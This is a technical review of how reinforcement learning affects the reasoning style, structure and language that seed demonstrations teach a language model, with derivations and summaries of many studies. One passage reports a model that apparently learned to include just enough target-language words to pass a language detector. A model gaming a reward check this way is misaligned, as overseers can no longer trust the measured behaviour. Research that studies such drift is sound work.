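Training adjusts q through its log-odds, z = log[q/(1 − q)], which can take any value while q stays between 0 and 1. A small change in z changes q by q(1 − q) times as much, so the gradient is:

dJ/dz = q(1 − q)(a − b)

The difference a − b determines which style gains, but the speed depends on the factor q(1 − q), which nearly vanishes when q is close to 1. In GRPO, this happens because when almost every rollout is in style A, the group's mean reward is almost exactly style A's success rate, so rollouts in style A have an average advantage near zero. Rollouts in style B may beat the mean, but they are too rare to shift the mix of styles quickly.

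If a = 0.60 and b = 0.66, the unseeded style B is somewhat better and the gradient favours it, but the gradient is 250 times weaker at q = 0.999 than at q = 0.5. In one unit of training time, a gradient of 1 would move the log-odds by 1. Following the actual gradient to an even split takes about 220 units from q = 0.9 and about 16,900 from q = 0.999. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, roughly doubles the speed at these success rates but does not remove the factor q(1 − q).

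### Styles that training rarely samples

The gradient above is an average over everything the model might write, but training uses only the rollouts it samples. If the rollouts in a group are independent, as *F-GRPO* (2026) assumes, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one rollout in style B is 1 − q¹⁶.

| Probability of style A (q) | Gradient factor q(1 − q) | Time to an even split | Chance of seeing style B in 16 rollouts |
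|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 220 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1,800 | 15% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 16,900 | 1.6% |

At q = 0.999, more than 98% of groups contain only style A. Training on such a group can reinforce one English solution over another, but it provides no comparison between English and the clipped style. Training can't reinforce a style that it never samples, even if that style would have worked well.

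Long runs weaken this protection. At q = 0.999, a run of 870,000 rollouts would still include about 870 in style B. A style would have to be rarer than about one in a million to never appear in such a run.

The few samples that do appear give a noisy signal. Suppose a group has one rollout in style B and 15 in style A, of which 9 are correct. The rollout in style B gets an advantage of about 0.77 if it is correct and −1.13 if it is wrong. Style B succeeds 66% of the time, so its average advantage is only about 0.13. A few early failures could therefore make style B even rarer before its higher success rate had any effect.

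### What a KL penalty preserves

The reference model for a KL penalty is usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning. Write π₀(y) for the probability of rollout y under the reference model and π(y) for its probability under the trained one. Training then maximizes:

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence, with β setting the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives:

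R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every rollout, this rearranges to:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The ideal result is therefore the reference model with each rollout reweighted by its reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, every correct rollout gains by the same factor, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes, whatever its wording. The odds of style A to style B become:

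[q/(1 − q)] × [a·exp(1/β) + 1 − a] / [b·exp(1/β) + 1 − b]

As β shrinks, the exponential terms dominate and the odds approach the seed odds times a/b. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this limit the filtered model because it is the reference model with its wrong answers removed.

Suppose the seeded model writes 10,000 rollouts, 9,900 in style A and 100 in style B. If the success rate is 0.60 for style A and 0.66 for style B, a filter that keeps only successful rollouts leaves 5,940 in style A and 66 in style B. Style B's share grows only from 1% to 1.1%. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this, because the ideal optimum can bring accuracy close to 100% within each style, which removes style B's advantage.

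### If each style's success rate is fixed

Chen and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which training can change how often a model uses each pattern of reasoning but not how well the pattern works. The reward for choosing a style is then its success rate, and the optimum under the same penalty becomes:

odds of A to B = seed odds × exp((a − b)/β)

With β = 0.001, which Chen and colleagues give as a typical value, the exponential is e⁻⁶⁰, so small that the seed odds of 99:1 no longer matter. Style A keeps its majority only if β is above about 0.013. When the penalty is weak, the better style takes over almost completely in this version, while the odds hardly change in the filtered model.

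There is some evidence that the success rate of each reasoning pattern stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics. The trained models used the more successful patterns more often, while the success rate of a given pattern sometimes barely changed. The researchers suggest that a model learns which pattern to choose more easily than it learns to carry one out better. They studied solution methods, such as when to check an inequality, so the finding may not apply to changes of language or tone.

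*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reaches a similar theoretical result. It groups rollouts into strategies according to whether training tends to strengthen them together. Under a KL penalty, the optimum puts nearly all the weight on the best strategy if that strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. The paper also reports that accuracy collapsed late in training in models from two families, with and without a KL penalty.

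### Training without a penalty

With fixed success rates and no penalty, the more successful style eventually takes all the weight, as long as training samples it. The seed set affects only how long this takes. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyses an idealized training rule in which each strategy's weight is proportional to its starting weight times exp(training time × success rate). The log-odds then move at the constant rate a − b, because the rule's rescaling of each update cancels the factor q(1 − q).

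How long a heavily seeded style lasts depends strongly on the choice of rule. Raising the starting odds from 99:1 to 999:1 multiplies the time to an even split by about 1.5 under Liu's rule and by about nine under the ordinary gradient. Practical training follows neither rule exactly, so neither figure predicts how many steps the style from a real seed set would last.

A third possibility favours the seeded style outright. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, consider a model that can adjust the probability of each response separately. For two responses x and y with the same reward, ordinary gradient training changes their log-odds at a rate proportional to:

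[π(x) − π(y)] × (1 − pass rate)

Of two correct responses, the one that starts out more likely increases its lead until all the model's answers pass. If the model had only one correct solution in each style, with probability 0.594 in style A and 0.0066 in style B, training would widen style A's lead even though style B is more accurate. Reinforcement learning would then amplify the seed set's effect.

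Reinforcement learning may also keep a model near its starting point without an explicit penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can reach solutions arbitrarily far from it. If this holds for style, fine-tuning could move a model's style much closer to the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning would then change it little. But their experiments measured how much models forgot earlier tasks, which is only indirect evidence about style.

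### What the two-style model omits

The model treats each question separately, but a real language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Li and colleagues tested how this matters in a tiny transformer that had learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 questions, their checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when every question had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 had the same one, the figure after training averaged 16%, though the ten runs varied widely. When the researchers gave each question its own parameters, it made almost no difference how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

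Like the shared wrong answer, a style of reasoning can appear on any question. If style B helps on most questions, each success makes the model more likely to use B on the others, including those where it has never tried B. B could then spread much faster than we would expect from the figures for a single question. A style that helps on only a few questions could become rarer because it fails on the others.

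The two styles' success rates may also change at different speeds. With 99% of its rollouts in style A, the model mostly practices that style, and its success rate there, a, could rise from 0.60 past 0.66 before style B has spread. The seeded style would then last because training had made it the better one. The questions could also get harder during training, and a style that was good enough at first could then succeed less often than the other.

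Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one, which lets small changes add up. Suppose training gets close to the filtered model before each replacement, and new questions then restore the success rates of 0.60 and 0.66. Each round multiplies the odds of A to B by 0.91, so style A would lose its majority after 49 rounds. The 90:1 result does not apply to recipes without a KL penalty. A proof discussed in a later section shows that drift can be unbounded.

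Even with a penalty, training may not reach the ideal optimum. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols and earns a reward if the first and last match. Each symbol can depend only on the one before it, so the model can't reproduce the filtered model's spread over the nine correct sequences. With β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, the same symbol three times. A language model might likewise settle on whichever style it can most reliably write correctly. The seeded style has a head start, but it won't necessarily be the one the model settles on.

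### How little text can select a way of reasoning

The two-style model assumes that a language model can switch between whole ways of reasoning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show that as few as two tokens can cause such a switch. They tested Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model solved 42.2% of the problems on its own. When the researchers started each response with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", it solved 77.9%, with no change to its parameters. A version the institute trained by reinforcement learning solved 75.0%.

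In one problem, 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and the model has to find how many students the school has. The model immediately gave the wrong number when its response began with "Answer", but when the response began with "Okay", it worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got it right.

The researchers found the opening without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings the model was already likely to write and sampled 16 solutions to each of 30 problems after each opening. They then chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. Openings made of random tokens gave little or no improvement. "Okay" lengthened the average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but it still scored higher when the researchers cut all responses to the same length.

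The opening word changed how the model reasoned as well as how often it succeeded. Phrases about checking the work appeared in 97% of responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To". The "To" responses read more like textbook solutions. Wang and colleagues also found that inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph greatly improved accuracy, but inserting it later made the result worse than leaving it out.

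The researchers then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the base model, with groups of 16 rollouts, a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. The probability of the opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and largely agreed after that. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the related argument that only a small fraction of token positions carry a useful training signal, even though GRPO trains on all of them.

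To find out how much depended on the opening, Wang and colleagues had one model begin each response and the other finish it:

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that continued | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Reinforcement-trained | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Reinforcement-trained | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Base | 77.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from how the model began its reasoning. The base model could already reason as well as the trained model, but it seldom started in a way that led it to do so.

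If a few tokens can select a way of reasoning, a few thousand demonstrations could plausibly be enough to establish one. When 5,000 examples all begin the same way, each one trains the model to produce that opening.

The opening worked because of earlier training data, in which "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues repeated a shortened version of that training with "okay" replaced by "chicken". Starting a response with "Chicken" then raised accuracy to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. Supplying "Okay" still worked about as well, but the chance of the model writing it after a blank line had fallen from 15% to about 5 in 10 million. At that rate, a run of 870,000 rollouts would probably not include it. A way of reasoning can therefore remain in a model's parameters but appear too rarely for reinforcement learning to find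 it.

Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, with no cold-start demonstrations, and measured accuracy rather than readability, so none of this tests a seed set. They found no effective opening for another base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The effect may be unusually strong in Olmo because so many of its training examples begin the same way. In a version of Olmo that had already been trained to reason, adding the opening made no difference.

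The speed of the change in Olmo is also weak evidence of how quickly a seeded style would fade. The successful opening, a blank line, initially appeared in 14% of responses, so about 91% of groups of 16 would have included it. It also had a large advantage. Without any help, the base model solved 72% of problems when its response began with a blank line and 25% when it began with a single line break. A style competing with a well-seeded one might appear once in a thousand rollouts and be only slightly more accurate.

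## Does the structure taught by the seed set survive reinforcement learning?

The structure of a chain of thought is the set of reasoning moves in it and their order. For example, one plain-English solution to the pen problem may work straight through to 69, while another guesses, checks the guess and starts again. Researchers have tested the persistence of structure more directly than that of language or faithfulness, mainly to learn which moves improve accuracy. Even so, *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) points out that most studies of how fine-tuning prepares a model for reinforcement learning look at the choice of questions and ignore the variety of reasoning written for them.

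### Four moves in a number puzzle

The most direct test comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines some given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers tracked four moves, which on this puzzle might look like this:

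- verification: "30 + 3 − 4 = 29, which is not 32";
- backtracking: "adding isn't working, so I'll try multiplying";
- subgoal setting: "first I'll make an 8 from 25, 30 and 3";
- backward chaining: "32 is 8 × 4 and I have a 4, so I need an 8".

"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, given the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. From the start, Qwen more often verified its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the goal, and its score rose as it verified and backtracked more. Llama showed little sign of these four behaviors at any point.

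To find out whether the moves caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the models on different seed sets before reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the demonstrations under instructions to use only certain moves. One set contained only backtracking, three paired backtracking with one other move, and a fifth used all four. Each of these five sets had 1,000 training examples. Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had empty chains of thought, and the other had chains of placeholder tokens as long as those in the four-move set. A last set used all four moves but included only solutions with wrong answers.

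| Seed set | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, alone or with other moves | Large gains for both models |
| All four moves, wrong answers only | Llama did as well as with the four-move set |
| Empty chains or placeholder tokens | Llama stayed at about 30–35%, as it did with no seed set |

A thousand examples were therefore enough to change what Llama gained from reinforcement learning, and the placeholder control rules out length alone as the reason.

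### Which moves grew and which faded

The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, count the moves in the primed Llama's output during reinforcement learning. When the seed set contained all four moves, verification and backtracking became more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining became rarer. Subgoal setting and backward chaining each lasted to the end of training when backtracking was the only other move in the seed set.

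So whether a move survived depended on what else was in the seed set. Gandhi and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as amplifying the moves that help and suppressing the others, but that doesn't explain why the same move fades in one run and lasts in another. One explanation may be that the moves compete, since training can shift a model only towards alternatives it already samples, as in the two-style model. A model trained on all four moves can replace subgoals with more checking, while one trained on only subgoals and backtracking has fewer alternatives. The 1,024-token limit on responses may have increased the competition, since each move uses tokens.

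This result is relevant to the choice between a varied seed set, like Huawei's for Pangu Embedded, and a uniform one, like DeepSeek's. On Countdown, reinforcement learning had more moves to select from when the seed set was more varied, and it discarded half of them. A uniform set might be better for a developer who wants a particular structure to last, at least if that structure doesn't reduce accuracy.

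The Countdown experiment tests persistence directly, but it is small. The models had 3 billion parameters, and the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning used the same type of puzzle. If each batch held 256 puzzles, the run produced roughly 256,000 rollouts, less than a third of the estimate for R1's final stage. The training also included a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). Gandhi and colleagues expect the task to strongly influence which moves grow or fade.

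A second experiment relied less on Countdown by drawing its seed data from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The researchers sorted the pages by whether they contained the four moves, and another model rewrote each group as 8.3 million tokens of questions, thoughts and answers. That is about as much text as 1,550 examples from R1's second fine-tuning, which makes it comparable to a small seed set. After training on the group with the moves and then on Countdown, Llama matched Qwen and made the moves often throughout. After training on the other group, it behaved much like the original Llama.

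Reinforcement learning can change how a model words a reasoning step without removing the step. Late in its training, the unprimed Qwen stopped writing checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the right one. On the example puzzle, that would look like "30 + 25 − 3 − 4 = 48, 30 − 25 + 3 + 4 = 12, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32". A reader can still see that the model rejected the first two attempts, but not why it chose the next one. This model had no seed set, so its behavior is evidence about the pressure from reinforcement learning, not about whether a taught structure persists. It does show that the number of written checks can fall while the model continues to check.

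### Moves that a seed set removes

Fine-tuning on the empty chains also made Qwen stop exploring the four moves during reinforcement learning, and the reward for correct answers did not bring them back. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen had used the moves from the start.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports a milder version of the same effect. Its experiments varied how many steps of conventional fine-tuning (the kind common before DeepSeek-R1) a model received before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps, enumeration of cases, verification and backtracking all peaked at lower levels during reinforcement learning than they did without fine-tuning.

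Both experiments test this directly, and they suggest that behaviors missing from the seed set stay missing after reinforcement learning. If the seed set contains only tidy solutions without mistakes, the trained model may therefore seldom correct itself in writing, even where correction would earn more reward.

### Right structure, wrong content

Earlier work on fine-tuning makes the success of the wrong-answer set less surprising. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged a set of demonstrations in various ways and measured what a model learned from each version. They did not follow this with reinforcement learning, so their results show what a model can learn from a seed set but not how long that learning lasts.

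The unaltered set held 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, and the student model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Some altered versions changed the content of the steps but kept their order. Others shuffled whole steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems.

| Training data | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the student before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
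| Correct solutions, undamaged | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reflective keywords, such as "wait", removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Disrupting the order of the steps removed the whole benefit, while corrupting their content lowered scores by a few points unless every digit was random. The smaller gaps are uncertain because two of the benchmarks are short. AIME has 30 problems, and three fewer correct answers there account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that the wrong-answer set lost. The losses from shuffling and replacing steps are too large for a few missed problems to explain.

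The keyword result matters for readability because it shows that a model can learn to reconsider its work from demonstrations that never contain "wait", a word that usually signals reconsideration. A model can also learn to use such words without reconsidering anything. After training on shuffled steps, the student opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. Some of these responses then cited calculations that appeared nowhere earlier. After training on demonstrations with two-thirds of the steps deleted, the student used such words 45 times as often as before fine-tuning and still scored 3 points lower.

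Counting reflective words is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model is reflecting. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the results of Gandhi and colleagues, whose classifier looked for reasoning behaviors instead of single words but still used only the text. A later section on faithfulness discusses whether written checks contribute to the answer.

### What decides which format wins

A seed set usually teaches one format, but the base model has already seen many others. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning selects among them. They trained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each in its own recognizable layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in prose. The researchers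 then ran reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems and tracked which format each model used.

In every mixture tested, the model soon settled on a single format. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections wrote almost exclusively in TinyGSM's format within one pass through the questions, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some solutions in prose and reached about the same accuracy.

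The format that became dominant was usually the one in which the model was most accurate before reinforcement learning, but there were exceptions. In one run, 62% of the model's solutions were initially in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant. The researchers then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The initial shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's became dominant and accuracy fell. A developer who sampled both models just before reinforcement learning would have had little reason to expect opposite outcomes.

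Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter model moved to prose when given the same mixture that had led the smaller model to TinyGSM's code. It did so even though prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM's code was its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at learning to solve problems in ordinary language. A shift to prose would help readability if it also occurred in much larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

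Reinforcement learning also made each format more uniform. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM mixed two kinds of quotation mark around the descriptions in its code, then settled on one during reinforcement learning. The choice doesn't affect the answer. This fits the prediction in *Wrong the Same Way* that, among outputs with equal reward, the more common one tends to become even more common.

These experiments show that an initial majority is not enough to make a format last. They are only indirect evidence about whether a seed set's format persists, because they varied the pretraining data and had no separate fine-tuning stage. A uniform seed set might also give a format a share closer to 99%, which would protect it in the two-style model in a way that a 62% share does not.

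### What reinforcement learning adds to imitation

Two later studies compare reasoning copied from demonstrations with reasoning after reinforcement learning. Pang and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations, all solutions to mathematics problems written by DeepSeek-R1. Their full recipe trained the model on these demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, and then on a mixture of subjects. A second version skipped reinforcement learning on mathematics, and a third used only reinforcement learning on the mixture.

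GPT-4o-mini tagged the moves in each finished model's reasoning. In some subjects, the version without the mathematics stage backtracked or verified about as often as the full recipe, but its overall score was 3.6 points lower for Qwen3-4B and 4.5 points lower for Llama-3.1-8B. Pang and colleagues infer that demonstrations help a model quickly imitate the surface of good reasoning, while reinforcement learning makes the moves effective. This is plausible, because a model can easily learn to write "Wait" for no reason. But the full recipe also had an extra stage of training, which could explain some of its lead.

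Subgoal setting appeared at a similarly high rate in all three versions, often close to 100%, including the one with no demonstrations, so the presence of subgoals in a finished model is weak evidence about its seed set. On Countdown, subgoal setting became less common. The difference probably lies in the tasks, since a Countdown puzzle involves only three or four numbers, whereas questions about code or financial tables usually need several distinct steps.

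There is evidence that reinforcement learning can substantially reorganize how a model plans its answers to open-ended requests, such as those for essay outlines and meal plans. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 6,000 requests. Gemini's own reasoning is hidden, so they asked it to write a simulated chain of thought before each answer. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 7,500 other requests, using a reward model trained on human preferences instead of an automatic check of correctness.

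On 1,024 test requests, they compared the reasoning of their best model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after reinforcement learning. After the warm start alone, the model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and then work from a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it first listed the constraints and subtopics, then grouped related ideas before planning the details. Its planning was also less linear, since it often went back to revise earlier parts.

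The reward depended only on the final response, so the kind of plan mattered only through its effect on the answer. The structure from the demonstrations changed anyway. Both styles are readable, and the later one may be more useful to a monitor because it states what the user asked for. However, the comparison probably overstates the change, because the researchers used a language model to search for the traits that differed most and then measured only those.

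Bhaskar and colleagues also repeated the training of Llama-3.1-8B with demonstrations from a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, keeping the requests and settings the same. Before reinforcement learning, the new version scored 2.3 points higher than the original on average across the benchmarks (33.5 to 31.2). Afterwards it scored only 0.3 points higher (42.4 to 42.1). Changing the source of the demonstrations could directly test whether their structure survives, but this comparison measured only scores. The researchers compared planning styles for only one seed set, so the two models may have reached nearly equal scores with quite different plans.

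### Passing on competence without style

In most seed sets, the student learns the teacher's method and its writing style from the same examples. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) separated the two when training agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already reason well on single questions. The teacher was the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and the training data came from 270 of its attempts at tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps.

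One student trained on the teacher's full reasoning and actions. Another trained on only the actions, each preceded by an empty space where the reasoning would have been. A third trained on the actions and a summary of the teacher's reasoning, which was at most two sentences long and placed outside that space. To limit other changes, every student also trained on a few of its own earlier outputs, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model on those outputs. In testing, all the students reasoned before they acted.

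| Model | Tasks solved | Reasoning opens with "Okay" | Reasoning opens with "The user" | Reasoning contains "Wait" | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7.3% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 541 |
| Trained on actions only | 17.9% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 219 |
| Trained on actions and summaries | 34.5% | 86% | 0% | 77% | 49 |
| Trained on full reasoning | 29.2% | 0% | 85% | 5% | 70 |
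| Teacher | 60.7% | 0% | 82% | 9% | 66 |

The student that copied the full reasoning took on the teacher's style almost completely after seeing only 3,704 turns. The student trained on actions alone became more than twice as successful and kept its own phrasing. Its reasoning became shorter overall, but on the first turn of a task, where most of the planning happens, the median length barely changed, from 4,739 tokens to 4,601. All the students had the same KL penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain why only some of them kept their style.

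A student can therefore acquire skill and style separately. A developer could in principle transfer skill from a teacher whose reasoning is hidden or hard to read while keeping the student's own readable style. But the method requires a student that already reasons well, and the wording counts cover only four phrases. Kopiczko and colleagues did not follow the training with reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether the student's original style would last longer under it than a copied one.

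Another way to preserve a model's style is to let it write its own demonstrations. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *M3OPD-Reasoner*, used this approach for most of the fine-tuning data in their work on images and video, partly because such examples change the model's way of reasoning less before the later stages of training. On science and mathematics questions with images, a model fine-tuned on its own solutions scored 63.4%, compared with 60.6% for one fine-tuned on a stronger model's. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning gave better results after a short warm-up on chains of thought sampled from the model itself than it did alone. Both comparisons measured accuracy, so they show that a developer can get a useful starting point without importing another model's style, but not that the model's own style survives reinforcement learning.

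## Does the language taught by the seed set survive?

The language taught by the seed set tends to survive reinforcement learning when the reward favours it, or when the model already reasons nearly as well in it as in any other. Otherwise, the model often drifts into another language. Researchers have been able to track this change because a program can count the words in each language, which makes the language of a chain of thought easier to measure than its structure.

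### DeepSeek's test

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports a direct test of persistence. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning in two separate runs of about 5,000 steps each. Only one run included a language consistency reward, which rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language. Consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The run with the reward had about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower programming scores.

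DeepSeek reports the results only in a chart. The chart's consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model trained without the reward wrote most of its reasoning in the intended language.

The starting model had also been trained on far more examples than a seed set usually contains. DeepSeek says the model was trained on R1's cold-start data, but like the other distilled models, it had learned from the 800,000 examples of the second fine-tuning, which DeepSeek had filtered for mixed languages. If that many filtered examples could not keep the language steady, a few thousand probably wouldn't have either. The test can't measure how much the examples slowed the drift, because both runs started from a model trained on the same examples.

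*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's chains of thought also often mixed languages during the first round of reinforcement learning, particularly when the prompts were in several languages. DeepSeek had translated and filtered the seed set to prevent this, and added the language-consistency reward when mixing appeared anyway.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a steeper change in a smaller model from the same family, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. They examined successive versions of it during reinforcement learning, using mathematics problems in English. The share of responses that switched between English and Chinese at least once rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps, 86% after 1,200 and 100% after 1,800. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses per version, so the trend is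 more reliable than any single figure.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures. One Chinese phrase in a long English chain makes the whole response count as mixed, but it barely changes the share of English words. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On Chinese problems, Li and colleagues found switches in 27.1% of R1's responses and 10.9% of R1-Zero's, but R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens outside Chinese, 0.82% compared with 0.38%. The switch counts seem to contradict DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero as the model that mixed languages, while the token shares are consistent with it. The researchers also always took the model's most probable next token, which may have hidden some of R1-Zero's mixing.

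### How the language reward works

DeepSeek's language consistency reward is the share of words in the target language:

R(language) = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

Suppose a model that should reason in English writes this for the pen problem: "First find the total, 84. Luego restamos fifteen pens, so 69 remain." The Spanish words mean "then we subtract". The chain has ten words, not counting numerals, and eight of them are English, so its language reward is 0.8.

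The effect on training depends on the weight of this reward relative to the reward for a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the language reward has a weight of 0.5. The mixed chain then earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and an all-English chain with the same answer earns 1.5. An all-English chain with a wrong answer earns 0.5. If all-English chains succeed at rate a and chains like the mixed one succeed at rate b, mixing earns more on average only if:

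b − a > 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1

Mixing would therefore have to raise the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and abandoning English altogether by more than 50.

Other developers use stricter rules. In *Think Natively* (2025), the language reward is 0 if both the reasoning and the answer are in the language of the question, and −1 otherwise. *R3S* (2026) describes a rule that gives no reward for a correct answer if the reasoning is in the wrong language, so a model can't gain anything by switching, even if it would be much more accurate in the other language.

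A strict rule depends on how well a program can detect the language. *Think Natively* also rewards reasoning that agrees with a reference solution in English. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that this combination often produced poor reasoning in the target language, with Chinese and English words scattered through it. The model had apparently learned to include just enough of the target language to pass the detector. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes a finer measure that scores how closely a response's characters and words overlap with a Swahili reference text. In early experiments, training on this score steadily raised a separate language detector's confidence that the output was Swahili.

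### Magistral: one language without borrowed reasoning

Mistral AI trained its reasoning model Magistral Medium without any cold-start demonstrations. It applied reinforcement learning to Mistral Medium 3, a model that already followed instructions but had not learned from another model's reasoning. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early experiments without language constraints often produced coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

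Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. A program removed mathematical notation and code before identifying the language of each part. Mistral also instructed the model in the prompt to use the user's language. It reports that the model then followed the user's language with little switching, even in languages outside the six. It checked this by conversing with the model and does not give a rate of switching.

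On translated versions of the 2024 AIME problems, Magistral Medium scored between 63.7% in Chinese and 69.3% in Spanish, compared with 73.6% in English. Mistral suggests the language constraint may explain the gap, but the model had a roughly similar gap before reinforcement learning.

Though small, the 0.1 reward for following the language rule may have been large enough for this model. A correct answer adds 0.9, so breaking the rule would increase the average reward only if it raised the success rate by more than about 11 points. The gaps between English and the other languages on AIME were 4.3 to 9.9 points. A model with a larger gap might need a larger language reward.

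Magistral shows that a model can reason in a consistent language without a seed set. Mistral did use one for Magistral Small, fine-tuning it on Magistral Medium's solutions before reinforcement learning. After the fine-tuning, its responses varied far less, as the two-style model would predict, and Mistral adjusted the training to encourage more exploration. That adjustment makes it easier for rare ways of writing to become more common, including languages the model rarely uses.

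### Reverting to the language of pretraining

Drift can go much further when a model reasons better in one language than another. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term "cross-lingual collapse" for a model's return to the dominant language of its original training, usually English. The researchers translated GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into five languages and trained models on it with a reward for correct answers. The models had learned to follow instructions but had no seed set, so the results are about whether a model keeps an existing language habit rather than one taught by demonstrations.

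| Model | Language of the problems | Words in that language, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 82.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 95.5% → 94.1% | 62.0% → 69.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thai | 87.2% → 8.3% | 36.6% → 68.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 98.8% → 99.3% | 34.8% → 39.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Korean | 82.3% → 0.2% | 12.8% → 71.1% |
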